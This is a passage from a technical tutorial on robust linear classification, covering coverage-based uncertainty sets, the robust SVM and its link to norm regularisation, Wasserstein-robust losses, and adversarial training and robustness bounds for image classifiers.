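The ball is so large because distance from the mean accumulates over all the measurements. With 100 measurements, a typical input is about 10 from the mean but deviates by only about 1 in any given direction. A ball that contains 95% of the inputs also contains the point 11.15 from the mean in the direction of the other class. The worst-case boundary has to account for that point, even though inputs from this class almost never fall that far in that direction. Looking for a region with a smaller volume doesn't help, because the ball already has the smallest volume of any region with 95% coverage of this class.

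By the Chebyshev bound, at least 95% of any distribution with unit variance lies on the near side of a plane √19 = 4.36 from the mean. With 11 or more measurements, the Gaussian ball extends further than that. Requiring coverage can therefore be more conservative than assuming nothing about the distribution's shape.

Hong and colleagues found the same excess in decision problems with one linear requirement, which was allowed to fail 5% of the time. With 11 uncertain Gaussian coefficients, they used 60 data points to set the shape of an ellipsoid and another 60 to set its size. Over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, the requirement failed 0.0013% of the time on average. With 50 coefficients and 1,237 data points, the failure rate was about 3 in 10¹². The decisions were safe in both cases, but their objective values were worse than necessary.

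### How far a region has to reach

In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) say that a set can provide a 95% guarantee without containing 95% of a distribution. They require the set to reach, in every direction v, at least as far as the 95% quantile of v·x, which is the value that 95% of the class does not exceed.

This is enough for any plane that has the whole set on its correct side. Let v be the direction at right angles to the plane, pointing from the set towards it. Along v, the plane is at least as far out as the set, and the set is at least as far out as the quantile, so at least 95% of the class is on the correct side. Conversely, if the set stops short of the quantile in some direction, a plane just beyond the set in that direction cuts off more than 5% of the class, so no weaker condition would work for every boundary the optimisation might produce.

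For the Gaussian class, the quantile is 1.645 in every direction, so a ball of that radius is enough in any number of dimensions. The ball contains 74% of the class in two dimensions, but fewer than one input in 10⁵⁰ in 100 dimensions. For the classes with means 4 apart, these smaller balls leave a gap of 0.71. The boundary halfway between them is guaranteed to misclassify at most 5% of each class, and its actual error rate is 2.3%.

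With real data, the quantiles are unknown. Bertsimas and colleagues use a statistical hypothesis test to collect all the distributions that the test does not reject, given the data. The true distribution is among them with a chosen probability, say 95%. In each direction, they then bound the worst quantile over all these distributions, and they build a convex set that extends to these bounds.

One of these sets closely resembles a reduced convex hull. If inputs can take only finitely many known values, the set consists of the weighted averages of those values in which no value's weight is more than 20 times (1/0.05) its probability, for any probabilities that the test accepts. Without the allowance for estimation error, this is the reduced hull of a class with ν = 0.05. In each direction it reaches to the average of the most extreme 5% of the class, which is always at least as far out as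 the quantile. For a Gaussian class this average is 2.06 standard deviations from the mean, so the sets of two classes with means 4 standard deviations apart overlap slightly. The overlap results from choosing a set that is easy to compute with, since the quantiles themselves do not in general define a convex problem.

Full convex hulls become too large as data accumulate. Bertsimas and colleagues show that requiring a condition to hold at every sampled point eventually amounts to requiring it at every point that can occur. The hulls of two Gaussian classes will therefore overlap given enough training points, however far apart their means are.

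### Calibrating the boundary itself

Another way to avoid oversized sets is to choose their size by how often the resulting decision's guarantee holds. *Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an investor splits money between two assets and wants a limit on losses that holds with 90% probability. A circular set with 90% coverage gives a limit of 1.93, which holds 98% of the time. A smaller circle with 56% coverage gives a limit of 1.25, which holds 90% of the time.

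Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, apply the idea to electricity grids with uncertain wind and solar output. They enlarge or shrink the set according to how often the resulting schedule breaks a limit on held-out data. A larger set can lead to more violations, because it produces a different schedule. Larger sets can cause the same problem for a classifier, by turning the boundary so that it misclassifies inputs it previously got right. To handle this, Stratigakos and colleagues replace the violation measure with an upper bound that never rises as the set grows. On two test grids, their method generally came closer to the reliability target than calibration by coverage did, at lower cost. Its guarantee holds on average, like that of conformal prediction.

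Chen and colleagues found that the sets with the smallest volume often did not give the lowest worst-case cost. A set can have a small volume and still extend far in the direction that increases the cost.

For a linear classifier, that direction is w. If w is fixed, the set has to reach the quantile only along w, so a half-space is the natural choice. Hong and colleagues get there through a second step they call reconstruction. They first solve the problem with an ellipsoid, then replace the ellipsoid with the set of all points that satisfy the requirement under this first solution, and choose the new set's size using held-out data. In classification, the new set is a half-space. A boundary can have all of the half-space on one side only if it is parallel to the half-space's edge, so reconstruction keeps w and moves b.

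In the experiment with 11 coefficients, reconstruction raised the average failure rate from 0.0013% to 1.6%, much closer to the permitted 5%. With 50 coefficients and 1,237 points, it raised the rate to 4.0%. The true failure rate exceeded 5% in 4.9% of the repetitions, just under the 5% of repetitions allowed at 95% confidence.

Statisticians use the same calibration in Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps one class's error rate below a limit and minimizes the other's. The "umbrella algorithm" in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) trains any method that produces scores, then chooses the threshold by ranking the scores of held-out inputs from the class with the limit. If the threshold were simply set so that 5% of these inputs are errors, the true error rate would exceed 5% about half the time in large samples. A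 5% limit with 95% confidence again requires at least 59 held-out inputs from that class. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both the limit and the risk of exceeding it to 10% by default, which requires only 22 held-out inputs.

To protect both classes, one can calibrate a threshold for each and place the boundary between the two thresholds, provided that they do not cross. With means 4 apart and 59 held-out points per class, they usually cross, because the most extreme of 59 scores is typically 2.27 from its class mean, and twice that is more than 4. With 1,000 points per class, the 39th most extreme score is typically 1.77 from the mean, which leaves a gap of about 0.46 for the boundary. The 95% balls would still overlap, however much data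 there were.

A region used only to place a boundary therefore need not surround its class. It should reach the 95% quantile in every direction the boundary might face, and if that direction is fixed, a half-space can end exactly at the quantile. The 95% level is a convention. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) observes that users typically choose such levels by rules of thumb, and proposes estimating the loss that would result from each level. In the example, half-spaces for the two classes can be disjoint at any level up to 97.7%. But a user who tries several levels on the held-out points and keeps the most convenient one needs fresh points to confirm it, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues reset the size of their polytopes.

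## Perturbed training points: the robust SVM and its norm penalty

A confidence region describes where a whole class may fall, while a much smaller set can describe the measurement error in a single point. If a scale is accurate to within 100 grams, a recorded weight of 70 kilograms could mean a true weight anywhere from 69.9 to 70.1 kilograms. The robust SVM puts a set of possible positions around each training point and seeks a boundary with every set on its correct side.

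### The worst position of a point

Suppose that the true position of training point xᵢ is xᵢ + δ, where all we know about the error δ is that ‖δ‖ ≤ r. The hard-margin constraint must then hold for every such δ:

yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) ≥ 1 whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

These are infinitely many constraints, but only the worst δ matters. The most that a movement of size one can change the score is the dual norm of w,

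‖w‖* = maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

A movement of size r can therefore lower the left-hand side by at most r‖w‖*, and the constraints reduce to a single one:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − r‖w‖* ≥ 1.

The dual norm depends on how we measure the size of δ. With Euclidean distance, the worst movement is parallel to w, and ‖w‖* is the ordinary length of w. If each measurement can be off by up to r independently, the worst movement shifts every measurement by r, each in its harmful direction, and ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. If instead the absolute errors add up to at most r, the worst movement puts the whole error on the measurement with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖* is that absolute weight. For w = (3, 4), the three values are 5, 7 and 4.

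In this method, each class's uncertainty set is the convex hull of all the small sets around its points. Sbihi and Couellan show that the robust problem has a solution if the hulls of the two classes are disjoint, so finding the boundary is again a minimum-distance problem.

### Balls shorten the gap, boxes turn the boundary

Suppose the small sets are Euclidean balls of equal radius r. Along any unit vector w, each class extends r further towards the other, so every margin shrinks by 2r and the direction with the widest margin stays the same. The closest points each move r towards the other along the segment that joins them, so their midpoint also stays the same. In the six-point example, r = 0.5 reduces the distance between the classes from 3 to 2, but the boundary is still x₁ = 0.5. At r = 1.5 the enlarged hulls touch and the problem no longer has a solution.

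The ordinary hard-margin SVM is therefore the best linear classifier against Euclidean errors of equal size. The robust version gives a different boundary only if some points are less certain than others. If (−1, 1) has r = 1 and the other five points are exact, the negative class extends to x₁ = 0 and the boundary moves to x₁ = 1.

Boxes can change the direction of the boundary even when they are all the same size. Suppose there is one positive point at (2, 1) and one negative point at (0, 0), each with a box that extends 0.4 from it in both coordinates. Without the boxes, the difference vector is (2, 1) and the boundary is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5. Moving the points within their boxes can shrink each coordinate of the difference by up to 0.8, so the shortest difference is (1.2, 0.2). The boundary becomes 6x₁ + x₂ = 6.5, which still passes through the midpoint (1, 0.5) but is much closer to vertical.

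The boundary turns because the same possible error matters more for the second measurement, where the points are 1 apart, than for the first, where they are 2 apart. If the boxes have a half-width of 0.5 or more, the second weight is zero and the classifier ignores that measurement. The benefit can be modest. With a half-width of 0.4, turning the boundary increases the margin only from 1.16 to 1.22.

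### Intervals, ellipsoids and error probabilities

Instruments are often more accurate for some measurements than for others. If measurement j can be off by up to rⱼ, the term r‖w‖* in the constraint becomes Σrⱼ|wⱼ|. El Ghaoui and colleagues studied classifiers for such interval data in the early 2000s.

An ellipsoid is a better description when errors in different measurements tend to occur together. Let Σᵢ be the covariance matrix of the error in xᵢ, and allow all errors within Mahalanobis distance κ of zero. The constraint is then

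yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − κ√(wᵀΣᵢw) ≥ 1.

This constraint resembles that of the minimax probability machine, with a training point in place of the class mean, and the Chebyshev bound gives it a similar interpretation. With κ = 3, the point's true position has the required score with probability at least 90%, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola used such constraints in 2006 for uncertain and missing data.

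The 90% refers to the true position of one training point. We can't infer from it what fraction of new inputs the classifier will classify correctly, because new inputs can fall far from every training point.

### When the classes overlap

For overlapping classes, the robust SVM uses the hinge loss at each point's worst position:

minimise ½‖w‖² + CΣ[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + rᵢ‖w‖*]₊,

where [t]₊ means t if t is positive and zero otherwise. The problem is convex. Adversarial training, covered in a later section, applies the same idea to neural networks, for which there is no such simple formula for the worst position.

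Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, derive the dual for Euclidean balls, treating b as the weight of an extra measurement that always equals 1:

maximise Σαᵢ − ½[‖Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ‖ − Σαᵢrᵢ]₊² subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Without the term Σαᵢrᵢ, this would be the dual of the ordinary SVM. A point has zero weight if its whole ball lies beyond the required score, and, as in the ordinary SVM, removing such a point does not change the solution. Nguyen and colleagues use bounds on w to identify these points before training is complete. They tested the method on 569 breast cancer records and 4,601 emails, with radii from 0 to 0.05. Training was 1.07 to 19 times faster on the cancer data and 1.5 to 9.9 times faster on the emails. They do not report accuracy, but removing these points should not affect it.

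### One budget for all the points

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, criticise separate sets for each point as too conservative, because they let every point take its worst position at once. They instead limit the total movement of all the points to a budget c. Their main theorem says that if no linear boundary separates the training data, then for every w and b

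maximum of Σ[1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)]₊ over all movements with Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c

= Σ[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)]₊ + c‖w‖*.

The worst-case loss is thus the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Adding such a penalty, called regularisation, is a standard way to stop a classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

The proof bounds the increase in total hinge loss, then shows that the bound is attained. Moving point i by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖δᵢ‖ × ‖w‖*, so all the movements together raise the total by at most c‖w‖*. Because the data are not separable, the boundary fails to classify at least one point correctly. That point's hinge loss is already positive, so moving it further in the wrong direction raises the loss in proportion to the distance moved. Using the whole budget c to move this one point in the worst direction adds exactly c‖w‖*.

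The overlapping example from the nu-SVM section has a stray positive point at (−1.5, 1). With w = (0.5, 0) and b = 0, this point has a hinge loss of 1.75, (−1, 1) has 0.5 and the others have zero, so the total is 2.25. With a budget of 1, the stray point can move to (−2.5, 1), which raises the total by 0.5 to 2.75. If instead each of the six points could move by 1, the total would rise by 3 to 5.25.

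The proof reaches the maximum by moving only one point. The theorem therefore also holds if only one point can move, by up to c, and Xu and colleagues prove it for every uncertainty set between this one and the full shared budget.

For separable data, the formula does not hold in general and gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the original six points, w = (2, 0) and b = −1 give every point a score of at least 3 in the correct direction. A budget of 0.5 can lower a score to 2 at worst, so the hinge loss stays at zero, but the formula gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.

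The C-SVM uses the penalty ½‖w‖² rather than c‖w‖, but with Euclidean distance both problems produce the same family of classifiers. At a C-SVM solution with non-zero w, the two penalties have the same gradient, relative to the hinge loss, if c = ‖w‖/C. In the overlapping example, C = 1/7 gives w = (0.5, 0) and so c = 3.5, which means this classifier also minimises the worst-case hinge loss when the training points can move by a total distance of 3.5.

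Whether a shared budget is less conservative than separate sets depends on its size, c. Xu and colleagues compare a budget of c with sets that let each of the m points move by c, for a total of mc. But if an instrument is off by r at every point, the total movement is mr, so the budget must be at least mr to cover it. A budget of mr allows every movement that separate sets of radius r allow, and also lets one point move by mr while the others stay where they are, so the worst case is at least as bad as with separate sets. Separate sets add r‖w‖* only for points whose sets reach past the required score, while a budget of mr adds mr‖w‖*.

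The theorem also links the choice of penalty to the kind of error. Penalizing the ordinary length of w assumes that errors are equally likely in all directions, and Xu and colleagues see this as a reason to rescale measurements to similar spreads before training. To find a suitable norm and budget, they suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a perturbed copy of the other.

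They go further and present robustness as the reason why regularised SVMs predict well. The argument treats the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. Pair each test input, where possible, with a training point of the same class within distance c, using each training point only once. The error rate on the test inputs is then at most

share of unpaired test inputs + c‖w‖ + average hinge loss on the training data.

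As the training and test sets grow, the share of unpaired points shrinks to zero. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that, with a suitable kernel and a penalty that shrinks slowly enough, the SVM's error rate converges to the lowest possible rate.

This proof is valid in the limit, but it explains little about real training sets. It divides the input space into small cells and pairs points that share a cell. With c = 0.5 and ten measurements, each between 0 and 1, there are more than 500 million cells, counting the two classes separately. About 300 billion training examples are then required for the bound to limit the unpaired share to 10%.

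### Moving probability instead of points

The condition that the data are not separable disappears if the worst case can split points. Give each of the m training points a probability of 1/m. The Wasserstein distance from this training distribution to another one is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one into the other. *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, from 2017, uses as its ambiguity set all distributions within a distance ε. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) shows that if labels cannot change and inputs can take any value, the worst average hinge loss over this set is

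(1/m)Σ[1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)]₊ + ε‖w‖*.

Apart from a factor of m, this is the formula of Xu and colleagues with c = mε, but it also holds for separable data.

The upper bound follows as before, because the hinge loss grows by at most ‖w‖* per unit of distance. To approach it, take a fraction γ of the mass at one training point and move it a distance of mε/γ in the worst direction. The mass is γ/m, so the average movement over the whole distribution is ε. Once the distance is large enough, this mass contributes

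(γ/m) × (1 − original score) + ε‖w‖*

to the average loss, where the score counts as positive on the correct side. As γ shrinks, the first term vanishes and the second stays the same.

For the earlier six separable points, with w = (2, 0), b = −1 and a total movement of 0.5 (ε = 1/12), the formula gives a worst-case average loss of 0.167. Moving the whole point (2, 0) left by 0.5 produces no loss. Moving a tenth of its weight left by 5 produces an average loss of 0.133, and moving a hundredth left by 50 produces 0.163. In the last case, one input in 600 is at x₁ = −48 and the rest have not moved.

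Such inputs may be impossible, because pixel brightness has a fixed range and a blood glucose level cannot be negative. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* also covers inputs with a limited range. The problem is then still convex, but the penalty formula becomes an upper bound on the worst case. The difference can be small. If both coordinates in the example must lie between −10 and 10, the worst case falls only from 0.167 to 0.153.

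The fixed labels are another strong assumption. If mass can change its label at a cost of κ, the problem becomes

minimise λε + (1/m)Σsᵢ over w, b and λ ≥ ‖w‖*,

where sᵢ is the larger of the ordinary hinge loss of point i and its hinge loss with the opposite label minus κλ. When κ is very large, the second value never matters and the simple penalty returns. Ordinary regularisation therefore treats every training label as correct.

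*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) summarises the correspondence for fixed labels, in which the radius is the weight of the penalty and the norm that measures movement determines which penalty appears. If the true distribution lies within the radius, the minimum of the penalised problem is an upper bound on the classifier's expected hinge loss, and thus on its error rate. A later section considers whether a Wasserstein radius describes the changes that occur in practice.

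Squared losses lead to a similar formula. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that if ε limits the root-mean-square movement, the worst average of the squared hinge loss is

(root-mean-square hinge loss + ε‖w‖*)².

If some points have a positive loss, one worst-case distribution moves each point in proportion to its loss. Points that already have the required score have zero loss, so they stay where they are, and there is no need to send a tiny mass far away.

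### Counting errors directly

Moving a little mass very far is effective because the hinge loss keeps growing beyond the boundary. But an input just past the boundary adds as much to the error rate as one 50 units past it, so the worst distribution for the error rate moves mass only as far as the boundary, starting with the correctly classified points nearest to it. For the six points and the boundary x₁ = 0.5, the nearest points are 1.5 away. With ε = 0.25, the total movement allowed across the six points is 1.5, enough to turn one of them into an error.

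To find the boundary with the lowest worst-case error rate, let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the wrong side, or zero if the point is already there. Mass from xᵢ must travel at least dᵢ to become an error. For any λ ≥ 0, the error rate is therefore at most

λε + (1/m)Σ[1 − λdᵢ]₊,

and by linear programming duality the best λ gives the exact worst case. Now scale w so that ‖w‖* = λ. For a correctly classified point, λdᵢ is then its score in the correct direction, and the expression becomes ε‖w‖* plus the average of the hinge loss capped at 1, known as the ramp loss. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) study this problem in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

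The cap also limits the influence of any single outlier to 1/m. But the ramp loss is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

### Perturbations under a kernel

With a kernel, the penalty guards against movements of the mapped points in feature space, but the errors occur in the original measurements. For the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ now sets the width of the kernel, it is easy to convert one into the other. The squared distance between two mapped points is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), so an input that moves by r in Euclidean distance moves in feature space by

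√(2 − 2exp(−γr²)) ≤ √(2γ) × r.

The movement in feature space never exceeds √2, however large r is. A classifier that tolerates all feature-space movements of this size also tolerates all input movements up to r.

The conversion can be very conservative, because most points in the feature-space ball do not correspond to any input. Suppose γ = 1, r = 0.1 and w is the mapped point of x itself. The ball has radius 0.141 and w has length one, so the bound allows the score to fall by 0.141. Moving x by 0.1 lowers its score only from 1 to 0.990. Xu and colleagues state that the maximum increase in score is the same whether the input moves or its mapped point moves within the ball. This example contradicts that claim, because no movement of x raises its score above 1, while the ball contains a point with a score of 1.141.

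With some kernels, the same input error moves a point farther in feature space at some inputs than at others. For a single measurement and the polynomial kernel (xx′ + 1)², changing the input from 0 to 0.1 moves its mapped point by 0.14, but changing it from 10 to 10.1 moves the point by 2.0. If the inputs are unbounded, no fixed feature-space radius covers an input error of 0.1. An extreme case is the kernel that equals 1 if two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, where any change to an input, however small, moves its mapped point by √2. Xu and colleagues point out that an SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly but gives the same prediction for every input it has not seen.

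The Gaussian kernel also makes every training set of distinct points separable, so the theorem of Xu and colleagues gives only an upper bound in its feature space. The Wasserstein formula is still exact in that space. When the original inputs are moved instead, the Wasserstein formula also becomes an upper bound, with ε multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel.

### Tests on real data

Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, tested whether robust constraints can replace the C-SVM's usual penalty, ½‖w‖². They removed the penalty and surrounded each training point with a set that contains only positive values. For a single measurement of 10 and a size parameter of 0.1, the set runs from about 6.2 to 15.2. On 50 training and 50 test wines, enlarging the sets affected test accuracy in much the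 same way as strengthening the penalty in the ordinary C-SVM. This fits the formula for separate sets, which adds a norm term for every point whose set reaches past the required score. But with only 50 test wines, each misclassified wine changes accuracy by two percentage points.

De Leone, Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification*, fit one hyperplane per class and assign a new input either to the class with the nearest hyperplane or to the one with the largest signed distance. They used data on 150 irises, 178 wines and 374 vehicles with fuel consumption ratings, with three classes in each dataset, and scaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1. They tested the robust version in nine settings, combining three radii (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) with three norms. The table shows the linear classifiers' average accuracies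 over 50 random splits.

| Data set and rule | Ordinary | Robust, lowest to highest | Robust settings above ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, nearest hyperplane | 91.8% | 79.2% to 94.5% | 8 of 9 |
| Iris, largest signed distance | 73.3% | 68.9% to 85.4% | 1 of 9 |
| Wine, nearest hyperplane | 96.9% | 94.1% to 97.4% | 5 of 9 |
| Wine, largest signed distance | 96.8% | 96.3% to 97.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Fuel, nearest hyperplane | 55.6% | 50.3% to 53.9% | 0 of 9 |
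| Fuel, largest signed distance | 58.5% | 52.5% to 60.9% | 2 of 9 |

De Leone and colleagues conclude that the robust model is better in five of the six cases, but in each case they compare the best of nine robust results with a single ordinary one. Across all settings, the robust model was more accurate in 19 of 54 comparisons. Boxes with a half-width of 0.1 raised the accuracy on Iris by 12 points with one rule and lowered it by about as much with the other, so these results make it hard to recommend a particular uncertainty set.

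With a Gaussian kernel and the nearest-hyperplane rule, even Euclidean balls of radius 0.001 reduced accuracy on the fuel data from 71.9% to 59.0%. De Leone and colleagues attribute the poor results to the kernel's sensitivity to strong perturbations. But for the kernel widths they tried, an error of 0.001 moves a mapped point by at most 0.016, while the mapped points have length one. That seems too little to cause such a drop, so the tuning or the solver may be partly responsible.

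De Leone and colleagues do not describe perturbing the test inputs. Their accuracies therefore measure how the robust model performs on ordinary data, not how much it protects against the input errors it was designed for.

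## Image classifiers under attack

The mathematics of the robust SVM also applies when someone deliberately changes an input after training. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary neural network that labelled 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attack could change every colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is usually written as 8/255, because image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the attack can shift each one by up to 8.

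In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two groups with discovering that deliberate changes to an input can fool a classifier. Biggio and colleagues searched for such changes to evade SVMs and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers.

Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because most of the changes cancel. If each of d measurements in a linear score moves up or down by r at random, the score typically shifts by about r times the length of the weight vector w. In the worst case, as in the robust SVM with boxes, it shifts by r times the sum of the absolute weights. With equal weights, the worst-case shift is √d times the typical random shift, or about 55 times for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

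### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts a set around each training image, usually a box that allows every colour value to change by up to r, and minimises the worst loss over these sets:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Here f is a neural network, θ is its weights and L is the loss. With a linear score and the hinge loss, this is the robust SVM without its penalty on w.

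The fast gradient sign method estimates the worst δ for a network. It calculates how the loss changes with each colour value and moves every value by r in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the exact worst point for a linear score, because the harmful direction is the same everywhere. In a network the direction changes from point to point, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the box whenever it leaves, though it can still miss the worst point.

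Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low value of this bound may mean that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. Wong and Kolter recall in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017) that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one conference before the reviews were finished.

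The closest points of the two classes' convex hulls determine an SVM because a linear boundary with two cat images on its correct side also has every point between them on that side. This also fails for neural networks. A network's boundary can bend, so it can separate classes whose hulls overlap, and it can label two cat images correctly but mislabel their average.

The closest pair of differently labelled training images still limits the size of attack that any classifier can withstand. If the two images are a distance D apart, an attack of size D/2 can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can then get both right. But many curved boundaries classify the training images correctly under every smaller attack, and which one is learned depends on the network and how it is trained.

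### Gradient descent and the robust SVM

With a linear score, adversarial training does lead back to the SVM. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse a score w·x with no bias and the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss that never quite reaches zero. For boxes of half-width c, the training objective is

Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢw·xᵢ + c‖w‖*)),

where ‖w‖* is the sum of absolute weights. They assume that some boundary through the origin has every box on its correct side. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then makes w grow without limit, while its direction approaches that of the robust hard-margin SVM. Roughly speaking, once the scores are large, each point's influence on the next step is proportional to exp(−worst-case score). The points with the lowest worst-case scores therefore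 dominate, and these are the support vectors of the robust problem.

Li and colleagues proved this convergence in 2020, but only for step sizes exponentially small in the number of measurements. Feng and Paudice proved it for any constant step size, which is closer to practice. They also showed that after t steps the distance between the two directions, each scaled to length one, is at most on the order of ln ln t / ln t, and that no faster rate holds in general.

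The example for the second claim has two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and boxes of half-width 0.25. Without the boxes, the best direction is (2, 1). With them it is (1, 0), because an attack can reduce the second measurement of the first point to zero. The classifier's distance from the robust SVM approaches ln ln t / ln t as the number of training steps t grows. This formula gives 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so a classifier trained for a realistic time is still some way from the robust SVM.

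For any number of steps T above a threshold, Feng and Paudice construct separable data on which the loss after T steps exceeds a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often. Their data set is a single point with one large measurement and 16T⁴ tiny ones, each smaller than the attack. The robust SVM gives the tiny measurements no weight, but gradient descent keeps overshooting zero on each of their weights, and the penalty c‖w‖* adds up the overshoots. In ordinary training on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step. The construction is extreme, and on any fixed data set the robust loss does tend to zero.

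All of this assumes a linear score and an exact solution of the inner problem.

### How far apart image classes are

A robust classifier for images can exist only if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, where distance means the largest difference in any colour value. The table shows the smallest distances they found. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the largest attack any classifier could withstand on all of them.

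| Data set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in the last two data sets. Such duplicates are also rare in other data sets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports none in CIFAR-10 and 8 in a sample of 40,000 ImageNet images.

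Yang and colleagues prove that separation of this kind is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that differently labelled images are always at least 2r apart, and give x the score

(distance to the nearest negative image − distance to the nearest positive image) / 2r.

At a positive image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r and the score by less than 1, so the score stays positive. The same argument works for negative images. If curved boundaries are allowed, the exact limit on the attack size is therefore half the smallest distance between a positive and a negative image, just as it is half the distance between the hulls for linear boundaries.

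### Lower bounds from matching

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) pairs images across two classes to calculate how many errors are unavoidable when some images are too close together. The smallest distance between images does not give this number.

An attack of size β can make two images identical if they are at most 2β apart. If one is positive and the other negative, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Let M be the largest number of such pairs that can be formed from k images of each class, using each image at most once. Any classifier then makes at least M errors on the 2k images, so its error rate is at least M/(2k). By the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory, removing some set of M images breaks up every close pair. The nearest-image rule then classifies all the remaining images correctly, so M/(2k) is the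 lowest possible error rate on these images. With 2,000 images per class and 600 pairs, for example, the lowest possible error rate is 15%.

This is a transport problem like the one that defines the Wasserstein distance, except that the cost of moving mass from one image to another is 0 if they are within 2β of each other and 1 otherwise. If C is the minimum average cost of turning one class into the other, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − C)/2.

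Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, with 2,000 training images per class. For CIFAR-10, with distance again measured by the largest change in a colour value, the bound stayed at zero up to an attack size of about 0.2, while existing defences had worked only up to 0.1. For MNIST, the bound was essentially zero until 0.5, where an attack can turn every image the same uniform grey.

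With Euclidean distance the bounds were more informative, but the networks still made more errors than necessary. Adversarial training did not converge for attack sizes above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

### Why separation is not enough

The nearest-image score is robust on the images used to build it, but a new image may be closer to the wrong class. Suppose each input is a single number, with a positive training input at 0 and a negative one at 1. A new positive input at 0.7 is 0.3 from the negative input, so a boundary at 0.85 would classify all three correctly under any attack smaller than 0.15. But the training inputs give no reason to put the boundary there, and the nearest-image rule puts it at 0.5, which misclassifies the new input. The distances from test to training images in the table have the same limitation, because they do not show how near a test image is to its own class.

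Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments show the size of this problem. Their adversarially trained network withstood a PGD attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% of the test images. The best variant they tried, which randomly switched off parts of the network during training, reached 52.3% on the test images. Robust accuracy also depends on more than the distance between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes three versions of MNIST, rescaled to have the same distance between classes, on which robust accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

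Yang and colleagues conclude that classifiers of real images can be robust without losing accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues show that robustness does reduce accuracy for some Gaussian classes, for which they can calculate the best classifier under attack. Suppose that inputs have 101 independent measurements with variance 1. The class means are ±1 on one measurement and ±0.2 on each of the other 100. An attack that shifts each measurement by up to 0.2 can erase the difference between the means on those 100 measurements, so the best classifier under attack ignores them and is less accurate on unattacked inputs as a result.

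| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 1.3% | 36% |
| Best under attack | 15.9% | 21.2% |

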